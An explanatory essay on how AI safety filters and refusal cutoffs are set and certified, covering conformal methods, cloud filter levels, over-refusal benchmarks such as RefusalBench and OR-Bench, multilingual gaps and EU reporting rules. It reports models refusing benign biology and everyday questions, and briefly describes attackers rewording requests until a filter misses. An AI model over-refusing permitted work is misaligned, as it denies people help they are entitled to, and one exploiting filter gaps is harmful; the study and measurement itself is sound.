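Outsiders have struggled to get evidence about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the case they know most about. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). In early December, a US judge refused to keep all the chats sealed and allowed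 only narrow redactions. OpenAI argues in the same litigation that it had no legal duty to warn the police, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. If the courts agree, the referral standard will remain largely the company's own choice unless lawmakers intervene.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including figures such as referrals by country or account bans. Outsiders could learn little from the total number of referrals alone, but they could roughly estimate precision if OpenAI also published how many accounts its staff reviewed and how many referrals the police found worth pursuing. To estimate misses, someone would have to check after each attack whether the attacker had used ChatGPT and, if so, at which step OpenAI had stopped escalating the case.

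## An asset manager's recipe for choosing a cutoff, and what a statistical guarantee adds

Financial firms are used to checking the statistical models they rely on, a practice known as model risk management. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts this practice to language models. All seven researchers worked at BlackRock, a large asset manager, though the views in the paper are their own. They wanted to limit wrong answers, not dangerous ones, but their procedure covers every step from a stated risk tolerance to a cutoff. AI companies' safety frameworks don't describe most of those steps.

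### From a tolerance to a score

The firm first lists what could go wrong with a particular use of the model, such as legal, financial or reputational harm. It then finds out how much of this risk the people responsible will accept. Sarmah and colleagues suggest offering them hypothetical choices between accuracy and errors, and fitting a curve to their answers to measure how strongly they avoid risk. This draws on prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Finally, the firm turns the result into a percentage. In the paper's example, people with a moderate tolerance accept 5% hallucination (answers that the source material doesn't support), which becomes a "confidence level" of 95%.

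Next, the firm collects questions, source passages and answers, and has people label each answer as hallucinated or not. It scores the answers with an automated metric, uses part of the data to find the cutoff for its chosen level, and checks that cutoff on the rest.

Sarmah and colleagues don't say how to measure a firm's risk tolerance, which is the hardest part. They assume the firm already has a percentage, so the 5% is only an illustration.

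They tried out the later steps on HaluBench, a public collection of about 15,000 questions and answers with human labels. After they removed very short answers and ones that the tools couldn't score, 7,703 remained. Three open-source tools, UpTrain, RAGAS and DeepEval, rated how faithful each answer was to its source passage. Each tool uses a language model to split an answer into claims and check them against the passage, and the score from 0 to 1 is roughly the share of claims that hold up. An answer passes if its score reaches the cutoff. One of the simpler methods in the paper gave these cutoffs:

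| Confidence level | UpTrain | RAGAS | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 97.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These cutoffs move in the wrong direction. A firm that accepts less hallucination should require higher scores, but here the required score falls as the level rises, and at 97.5% every answer passes. This happens because the level in this method is the share of faithful answers that pass. It limits how many faithful answers the firm discards, but not how many hallucinated ones it accepts, so a firm that wanted at most 2.5% hallucination would end up with no filter. Sarmah and colleagues concede that a cutoff of zero is uninformative, but they attribute it to the method's limited ability to distinguish faithful answers from hallucinated ones.

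They also describe a method that limits the right error by setting the cutoff so that only 5% of hallucinated answers pass. The share of hallucinations among the answers users see still depends on how often the model hallucinates. Suppose 80% of faithful answers pass. Hallucinations then make up about 1.5% of the answers users see if the model hallucinates a fifth of the time, and about 6% if it hallucinates half the time.

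The paper's preferred method, conformal prediction, can leave an answer undecided. It gives each answer a set of possible labels, which includes the true label at the chosen rate if new answers resemble the labelled ones. A set with both "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated" is always right but doesn't help the firm classify the answer. In one version with UpTrain's scores, 15% of answers got both labels at the 80% level and 63% did at the 95% level. With RAGAS's scores at the 99% level, every answer got both labels. A firm with a strict tolerance would need people to check most of its answers.

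UpTrain's cutoff in that version was 0.451 at the 90%, 95% and 97.5% levels because the scores cluster around a few values. A risk committee would therefore get the same filter whether it chose to accept 10% or 2.5%.

Anyone can repeat the experiment, since the data and tools are public. To check a real firm's cutoff, an outsider would also need the firm's risk tolerance and labelled data.

### The levels that customers can set

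A company that builds a product on someone else's model often has to pick from a few filter levels rather than set a cutoff as precise as 0.451. The same level name means different things on different services.

| Service | What the levels measure | Setting that blocks most | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Severity | Low | Medium |
| Google's Gemini API | Probability | Block most | Off |
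| Gemini on Google Cloud | Probability, or probability and severity | Block most, or "low and above" | Off |
| Amazon Bedrock | The classifier's confidence | High | Not stated by AWS |

By default, Microsoft blocks content graded medium or high severity for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. It defines each grade in writing, so a customer can compare the grades with its own policy. For text about violence, the medium grade includes historical references to genocide that don't endorse it, so a company whose chatbot teaches history might need a looser setting. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can change a filter's severity level but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off.

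The labels could mislead a customer. In its overview of these controls, Microsoft calls the Low setting "Least restrictive" and the High setting "Most restrictive", but Low blocks everything from low severity upwards, while High blocks only the most severe content.

Google's *Safety settings*, which covers the interface developers use to build on Gemini, warns that its levels are based on the probability that content is unsafe, not on its severity. "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", even if the customer considers the second worse. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google relies on the model's own behaviour. An older version of the page gave the default as blocking content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google always blocks certain core harms, including content that endangers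 children, whatever the customer chooses.

Business customers can also use Gemini through Google Cloud, where the filters score the probability and severity of harm separately. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, requests sent by software use both scores by default, and the filter blocks content if either score reaches the chosen level. The web console uses only probability, so two employees who choose the same level can get different filtering if one uses the console and the other sends requests through software.

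Amazon's scale runs in the opposite direction from Azure's. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the customer chooses a filter strength, and a low strength blocks only what the classifier flags with high confidence. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* says the customer picks a strength for each category, but it gives no default. *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, by the cloud-management software company Turbot, lists medium as the console's default for the five main harm categories.

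The cost rule needs both a probability, which reflects how sure the classifier is, and a measure of how bad a miss would be. Severity levels and probability levels each provide only one of the two. Customers can partly compensate by choosing stricter levels for the categories that worry them most.

The documentation for these settings gives no error rates, so a company with a numerical risk tolerance has to measure each level on its own traffic. It may find that one level misses too much and the next blocks too much. Google Cloud has an option that returns the scores without blocking anything, which lets customers set their own cutoff, but it isn't available to everyone.

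### A cutoff for the model's own refusals

Filter levels don't change how often the model itself refuses. Developers have usually adjusted that rate by retraining the model with more or fewer examples of refusals. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to adjust it with a cutoff instead.

The researchers trained the model to begin every refusal with one special token and every ordinary answer with another. If the probability that the model gives to the refusal token exceeds the developer's cutoff, the system inserts that token and the model normally goes on to refuse. In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", which is by H. G. Wells. The model corrects the mistake when the cutoff is low but invents a date when it is high.

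To reach a chosen refusal rate, a developer can run a set of labelled prompts through the model, record the scores and try different cutoffs. This takes little compute because the model only has to produce the first token of each reply and needs no retraining.

The cutoff still trades missed refusals for unnecessary ones. Jain and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,000 prompts that it should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. With a cutoff of 0.1, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 99.5% to 100%, while refusals of acceptable prompts rose from 13% to 23%. Using separate tokens for different reasons to refuse worked better. Lowering the cutoff for only two of five categories raised refusals in those categories by 5 and 8 percentage points, while refusals of acceptable prompts rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

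The token doesn't fully determine whether the model answers. In 46 of the 323 cases where the model began with the token for answering, it refused anyway, so a developer should count actual refusals as well as tokens. Jain and colleagues also assumed that users weren't malicious.

### Learn then Test

A cutoff that meets a limit on one sample of requests may exceed it on the next. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method that allows for this. The organisation chooses a tolerance α and a small probability δ of being wrong. The method then looks for a cutoff λ whose true error rate R(λ) satisfies

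P(R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

To limit misses to 1% with 95% confidence, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect n harmful requests that played no part in training the classifier, and score them.
2. Start with the strictest cutoff, count the misses k, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true miss rate.
3. If the bound is no higher than 1%, move to the next looser cutoff and repeat. Stop at the first one that fails.
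4. Use the loosest cutoff that passed, since it blocks the fewest harmless requests.

The fixed order matters because a developer who tried hundreds of cutoffs and kept whichever looked best would have a good chance of finding one that passed by luck.

A common choice of bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound,

U(λ) = BetaInv(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k),

where BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative probability. In plainer terms, U is the true miss rate at which k or fewer misses in n requests would have a probability of only δ.

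The earlier example of the Neyman-Pearson rule had 1,000 harmful requests and a 1% cap, and put the cutoff where ten were missed. With ten misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.7%, so that cutoff would fail. A cutoff can miss at most four of the 1,000 requests and still pass.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the method's guarantee on the error holds however good or bad the underlying model is. But if the classifier is poor, the developer gets a very strict cutoff or none at all.

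Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. It keeps the average error rate within α, and its condition for a miss rate is

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,000 harmful requests and a 1% limit, this allows nine misses instead of four. But the average is over all the samples the developer might have drawn. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which applies a conformal test to text models have memorised, notes that such a guarantee doesn't show how far the true rate for a particular sample may be from the target.

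The choice of unit can make either guarantee meaningless. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control for AI agents that operate phones, and gives the example of a 1% budget for harmful actions. Its formula counts every action the agent proposes. If fewer than 1% of those were harmful, an agent with no safeguard would stay within the budget.

*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a tutorial for the open-source software MAPIE, compares certified cutoffs with those that simply performed best on a sample. An AI judge with simulated scores has to flag hallucinated answers with a precision of at least 80%. On new data, the simple cutoffs gave a precision of 80.6%. The certified cutoffs gave 87.3%, but the judge left 8% of the answers undecided.

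### Three thousand harmful requests

If a classifier misses none of the n harmful requests, the Clopper-Pearson bound simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/n). To certify a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a developer therefore needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

harmful requests without a single miss. The number rises quickly if the classifier misses a few.

| Limit on the miss rate | Requests needed with no misses | With one miss | With five misses |
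|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 103 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 10,500 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 105,000 |

The choice of bound can matter even more. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a standard bound that adds √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate. With that bound, certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% would take more than 1.8 million requests with no misses.

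Even 3,000 real examples are hard to find. The chat service in the earlier example receives 100 harmful requests a day, but its operators mostly know about the ones the classifier caught, and a sample of those would make the classifier look better than it is. The company could write harmful requests itself, but 30 rewordings of each of 100 questions aren't 3,000 independent examples. If the classifier treats all rewordings of a question alike, they count as only 100 examples, too few to certify a miss rate below about 3%. Hu's benchmark has roughly 700 harmful items, so it couldn't certify a rate below 0.4% even for a moderator that caught them all.

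The rate of wrongful blocks is easier to certify because harmless requests are plentiful. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) set a conformal cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4 as it screened emails. The share of legitimate emails it flagged fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, and the share of bad emails it caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of 10,000 emails were bad, the new cutoff would spare about 314 legitimate ones and let through about 13 more bad ones. The guarantee covered only the rate of wrongful flags. Claude's scores also took just 10 or 11 different values, which left few cutoffs to choose from.

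Small samples can lead a certification method to reject models that are good enough. Shen (2026) tested eleven small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Each model stated its confidence in every answer, and a person would take over if the confidence was below a cutoff. Shen used 200 labelled questions per set to look for cutoffs that met an error limit with 95% confidence. Cutoffs qualified for only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set at a 20% limit, and for none at a 10% limit.

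The strongest model, Qwen2.5-14B, got only 8.1% of its answers wrong on the science questions that Shen had kept for testing, so it probably met the 10% limit there. But 200 questions were too few to prove it. Even with a single cutoff, a model could pass with at most 12 errors in 200, or 6%, and Shen's correction for trying many cutoffs lowered that maximum further. Shen argues that refusing to authorise a model is the right default when the stakes are high. That is sensible, but a company that reads "not certified" as "unsafe" may drop a good model that only needed more data to be certified.

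### Wrong answers and harmful ones

Most of this research limits wrong answers. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Learn then Test to decide when a model should decline a programming task it would probably fail. *IntroConformal* (2026) limits false claims by models that describe images. The fallback for a wrong answer is often easy, because the system can say it doesn't know or pass the question to a person. Labelled examples are also easier to get, since ordinary use produces plenty of mistakes.

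*C-SafeGen* (2026) overstates the gap in research when it says that conformal analysis "has yet to be adapted for LLM safety certification". *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) had appeared more than a year earlier, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several uses in safety, including limits on toxic text.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) is the closest match to a refusal threshold. It certifies the share of attacks that a filter misses. The filter is a general-purpose language model that gives a verdict without a score, so there is no cutoff to move. The method searches for a set of instructions that keeps the certified miss rate below the tolerance and lets through as many harmless requests as possible. Its guarantee, like the others, assumes that the attacks in the labelled data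 come from the same source as those in use.

### When attackers don't resemble the sample

That assumption can fail even when nobody is attacking. Shen took cutoffs that worked on the science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. All five models in this test exceeded the 20% error limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues, however, report that their rules transferred well from one set of programming problems to another. The effect of a change of data therefore has to be measured case by case.

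An attacker changes the data on purpose, by rewording a request until one version gets through and then reusing that wording. The miss rate on that attacker's requests is then close to 100%, even if a certified rate of 0.1% was correct for the kind of requests it covered.

A developer can make the sample more like real attacks by including the work of skilled red-teamers. It can also certify each known type of attack separately, so that the average doesn't hide a weakness in one type. Certifying 20 types at a 0.1% limit takes at least 60,000 harmful requests and still doesn't cover any type that nobody has thought of.

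Another approach is to watch for unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) sets an alarm using only known sources of jailbreaks, then tests whether it goes off when prompts start to come from a new source. The method chooses the lowest cutoff that keeps false alarms within preset caps. It can't cap missed attacks from new sources in the same way, because the sample used to set the cutoff contains none.

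A company can also renew its certificate. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which concerns systems that look up documents to answer questions, a monitor compares the observed error rate with the rate in the current certificate. When errors become too frequent, the operator labels fresh data and certifies a new cutoff. The method also accounts for repeated checks, so frequent monitoring doesn't weaken the guarantee. In a chat service, errors are hard to detect because misses are so rare among the answered requests.

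*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* relies on conformal decision theory, which controls long-run risk without assuming anything about where the requests come from. Such methods adjust the cutoff as errors are discovered. This could work for a customer-service chatbot, whose users complain when an answer is wrong, but it would not work for weapons requests, because those misses go unreported. A limit on the long-run average also offers little protection if the first miss leads to a catastrophe.

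## Biology research questions as an outside test of refusals

Outsiders can't see an AI company's cutoffs, but they can send its models a fixed set of questions and count the refusals. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models this way with 141 questions about protein design, the use of software to invent or modify proteins. The researchers work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and had run into such refusals in their own work.

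The questions come in 47 groups of three, with the same kind of work applied to a different protein in each question. In one group, the task is to make a new protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. The researchers assigned these levels by rule, using public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms. Because the task stays the same, a difference in refusals within a group should reflect the target.

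Each model answered every question five times. Three AI judges labelled each reply on a scale from full help to outright refusal, and the majority label counted. The published refusal rates combine outright refusals with evasive replies. The paper's methods section instead describes combining outright refusals with unusable replies, which would lower GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on the dual-use questions from 42% to 31%.

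A separate set of 15 questions asked for practical help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Weidener and colleagues expected any well-aligned model to refuse these at least 95% of the time. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All 141 questions | The 15 harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
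| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest overall rate, 0.1%, which was more than 94 percentage points below the highest on identical questions. The perfect scores in the last column are limited evidence because they come from asking the same 15 questions five times, and the repeats add little information. A model that refuses all 15 could still have a true miss rate of up to 18% on questions of that kind.

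### Equal refusal rates, opposite errors

Suppose two models each receive 50 harmful and 50 harmless questions, and each refuses half of the total.

| | Harmful refused | Harmful answered | Harmless refused | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Model B | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

Suppose models A and B each take a test of 50 harmful and 50 harmless biology questions. A refuses 45 of the harmful questions and 5 of the harmless ones, while B refuses 5 of the harmful questions and 45 of the harmless ones. Both refuse 50% of the questions, but A makes the right decision on 90 and B on only 10. Their refusal rates match only because the test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless questions. On ordinary traffic, where almost every question is harmless, A would refuse about 10% of requests and B about 90%.

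The real results include a milder version of this. GPT-5.5 refused far more of the benign questions than Claude Opus 4.5 did, but fewer of the dual-use ones. It also refused fewer questions overall, which makes it look less cautious.

Weidener and colleagues subtract a model's refusal rate on benign questions from its refusal rate on dual-use questions. The result, Youden's J, is 1 if the model refuses every dual-use question and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate and a J of 0.04.

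From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, J fell from 0.67 to 0.23 because refusals of benign questions more than doubled. The paper calls this a regression, not a safety improvement. But its questions could not have shown an improvement, since Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use question and all 15 harmful ones. If Anthropic had widened its safety margin to catch disguised requests, only a test with disguised requests would show the benefit, though protein designers would still have more of their benign questions refused.

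### A refusal by the model or a block by a filter

When a company's filter blocks a reply, the researcher may receive a marker for the block instead of an answer. Weidener and colleagues kept track of these blocks but counted them as refusals. On the 15 harmful questions, every refusal from Anthropic's models was one of these blocks.

A follow-up test gives better evidence about the other questions. The researchers put 36 of them to five models under four standing instructions, the strictest of which told the model to refuse when in doubt. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 87% of the questions under the strict instruction and none under the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 81% both with no instruction and with the strict one. Most of the Claude refusals in this test were also filter blocks, which would explain why an instruction to the model made so little difference.

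Instructions may still have some effect on the filter. When the instruction described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher, Sonnet's refusal rate on benign questions rose from 42% to 62%, possibly because the model gave fuller answers, which were more likely to trigger a filter that checks answers.

The paper also points out that safety policy was the recorded reason for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals in the main test. This is weaker evidence because the study automatically assigned that reason to blocked replies.

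The test measures different things depending on whether a filter or the model itself produced the refusal. A filter has a cutoff that the company can move without changing the model. The model's own tendency to refuse usually has no such cutoff, though a customer can often shift it with an instruction, as with Nova Pro. The same model might therefore refuse much less through a service with a different filter. For this reason, Weidener and colleagues attribute their results to Anthropic's whole "deployed access path". After they adjusted for the task and the level of risk, the odds of a refusal through that path were about 21 times as high as elsewhere, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 78.

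Anthropic's refusals also depended on the task. Even for benign human proteins, its models refused 10% of questions about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing enzymes. Even if the company's own figure of 0.05% for its weapons classifiers is accurate across all traffic, it is almost no help in predicting how often an enzyme designer will be refused.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) had the same difficulty when it tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Companies' filters blocked so many runs that only a fraction tested whether the model itself would refuse. Refusals tended to depend on the wording of a request, so a routine task containing an alarming word could be refused while a hazard hidden in a protein file went unnoticed.

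### XSTest, OR-Bench and the link between safety and over-refusal

Researchers had been measuring over-refusal on general questions since 2023. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, one safe question is about killing a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Without its standard safety instruction, the model fully refused only 14%. Meta dropped the instruction after an early version of the paper and other criticism appeared.

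A model from Mistral answered nearly all of the safe questions but also complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model. With a safety instruction, it was safer but fully refused about 10% of the safe questions. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones.

Newer models soon answered almost all of the safe questions, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger and harder test. The researchers used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones, then kept those that at least two of three AI moderators labeled safe. The resulting 80,000 prompts include a hard set of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. The test also includes 600 harmful prompts.

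Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing the hard safe ones was 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Most models had apparently become safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds. Across successive versions of GPT-3.5, refusals of the hard safe prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful ones.

Some of that correlation may come from wrong labels. In a check against experts, the moderators passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts they kept could be harmful, or about 1,450 of the 80,000. The hard set contains only prompts that several models refused, and models are especially likely to refuse harmful prompts. So the share of harmful prompts there could be much higher than 1.8%, and a careful model would lose marks for refusing them.

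### Whether the link has weakened

A similar correlation can be calculated for 2026 from the rates published in RefusalBench. The rank correlation between refusals of the benign questions and refusals of the 15 harmful ones is about 0.82 across all 19 models, or 0.71 without Anthropic's four. By rank alone, the link in biology is still strong.

But ranks ignore the size of the differences. Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super refused between 89% and 100% of the harmful questions and no more than 4% of the benign ones. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models on biology, also concluded that a model can refuse more high-risk questions without over-refusing more. The audit of 21 models in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* supports the same conclusion. A model no longer has to refuse many harmless questions to be safe on plainly harmful ones, though several models still refuse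 many harmless questions.

Moving the cutoff of one classifier still reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and sometimes a small reduction brings a large increase. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added a correction step to three small open models. After the model replies, a verifier scores how strongly the question calls for refusal. If the score is high and the model answered, the system substitutes a refusal. If the score is low and the model refused, the model tries again.

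When each model had its own pair of cutoffs, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 12 to 44 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and test set. The effect on safe prompts was mixed. Qwen3-4B refused 46% of the safe prompts from OR-Bench, down from 55%, while Llama-3.2-3B refused 14% of those from XSTest, up from 4%.

Chang and colleagues then raised the cutoff for substituting a refusal from 0.70 to 0.95. Over-refusal fell by at most 3 points, but refusals of harmful prompts fell by as much as 17. On the OR-Bench prompts, nearly all of the two Qwen models' remaining over-refusals came from the models themselves, so changing the cutoff can't undo them. A company with the same problem would gain little by loosening its filter and would have to change the model.

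### One cutoff in many languages

The same cutoff can also produce very different error rates for speakers of different languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six languages with little, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. They refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in those six languages, so the refusals were not random.

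The researchers calculated a harmfulness score from each model's internal activity. The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in most of these languages, but harmful prompts scored lower than they did in English. For example, if harmful prompts mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.9 in English and between 0.4 and 0.7 in Swahili, a cutoff of 0.6 would catch nearly all the English ones but miss many in Swahili.

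Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to adjust a classifier and its cutoff, then used the classifier's output to strengthen or weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Refusals of harmful prompts in the six languages rose to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only to 13%. Without the examples, the method made Llama worse, shrinking the gap between its two refusal rates from 27 points to 19. With them, the gap grew to about 42 points.

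A new cutoff can't help much where the model barely distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Yoruba, the unmodified Qwen model refused 44% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones, so Yoruba speakers got less protection and less help than English speakers. A test written only in English, such as XSTest, would not detect this problem.

### Who decides what a model should refuse

A benchmark counts errors by its authors' standard, which may differ from the company's. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that models should refuse their unsafe prompts "for most applications". In OR-Bench, the standard was the majority judgment of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cui and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus as a moderator but rejected it as too conservative. When tested, it refused 91% of the hard prompts. Claude may have been overcautious, but the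 standard already excluded its judgments of what was safe. That exclusion doesn't fully explain its high refusal rate, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the judges and still refused 88% of the same prompts.

A measured refusal rate depends on which prompts are chosen as well as how they are labelled. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) picked prompts close to the point where models switch from answering to refusing, and the average refusal rate was much higher than on OR-Bench's general pool. YouTube estimates what its users see by sampling views at random, but neither set of prompts estimates how often an ordinary user is refused.

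The hardest questions to judge in RefusalBench are the dual-use ones. A protein that binds to a toxin could be a step towards an antidote, and the paper says these questions have a legitimate research context. Yet its main measure gives a model credit for refusing them. If only refusals of the 15 harmful questions earn credit, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, the second-highest score, while Claude Opus 4.5 stays at 0.67. Weidener and colleagues publish both versions and prefer the main measure because it is the harder test. They concede that no independent experts judged whether refusals of the borderline questions were warranted.

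J also includes a tolerance for errors, because it gives a percentage point of misses the same weight as a percentage point of wrongful refusals. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, J counts one miss as heavily as about 100,000 wrongful refusals. If the dual-use questions do deserve refusal, a company that considered a miss more than about 160,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal would, at that rate, have reason to prefer Opus 4.5's results to Grok's, despite Grok's better J.

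*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening tool for biological research plans. The tool's own certificate sets the tolerance for wrongful refusals at 3%. The tool refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which puts the upper bound on its wrongful refusal rate at 1.03%. That meets the 3% limit but narrowly misses a 1% limit, which would have required 299 plans without a refusal. The calculation treats the plans as independent, although they came from fixed templates.

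An AI company could make outside tests more informative by first labelling the questions under its own policy. Refusing a question labelled as allowed would be an error by the company's own standard. If the system refused a question labelled as forbidden, critics could challenge the policy instead of the classifier. Many of Claude Fable 5's biology blocks at launch would have been refusals of the second kind.

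## European Union rules that make companies write down error rates and risk limits

Outside tests like RefusalBench can count a model's refusals but can't measure how often a company's filters make mistakes on real traffic. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation, but not the error rate they would tolerate. AI developers who sign a code of practice under the EU's AI Act must explain how they decide which severe risks are acceptable, but they don't have to report how often their models refuse wrongly.

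### What platforms have to report

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the indicators down by official EU language. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists these large services, with reports up to August 2026, and none of them is a stand-alone AI chat service.

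Platforms used to choose their own measures. An older edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report* gave the number of appeals and the number that succeeded in place of an error rate. In September 2023, TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* defined the error rate as the share of appealed removals that TikTok reversed, which was about 6%. Its next report, *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023*, used all the automated decisions being assessed as the denominator, and the rate came to 1.4%. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 videos, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and 1,200 appeals succeed. The same mistakes produce an error rate of 6% by the old definition and 1.2% by the new one. TikTok also counted a broader range of actions the second time, so the change in definition may not explain the whole drop.

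*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template in which platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system, such as a classifier, and explain their choice of indicators. The instructions do not give a formula, a sampling method or a minimum score. They also refer to recall "for automatically removed content", which is confusing because recall depends on the harmful content a system failed to remove, and a platform that checked only its removals would not find any of it.

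### Three platforms and three kinds of recall

The first reports to use the common template cover July to December 2025, and platforms published them in February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures from the eight largest social media platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The table shows five of those platforms. The last column is calculated from the other three and does not appear in the reports.

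| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of the sample that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

If a platform calculated its accuracy A, precision P and recall R from one sample, the share of that sample that broke the rules is

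π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P].

The ratio divides the share of all decisions that were wrong by the number of misses and wrongful removals per item that broke the rules.

On this calculation, Facebook and YouTube measured their systems on content that was nearly all harmless, as ordinary posts are, while TikTok's sample consisted almost entirely of violations. This is probably because TikTok calculated recall by dividing its automated removals by all the violations it found, which leaves out those that neither its software nor its staff noticed. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, the same figure as TikTok's recall.

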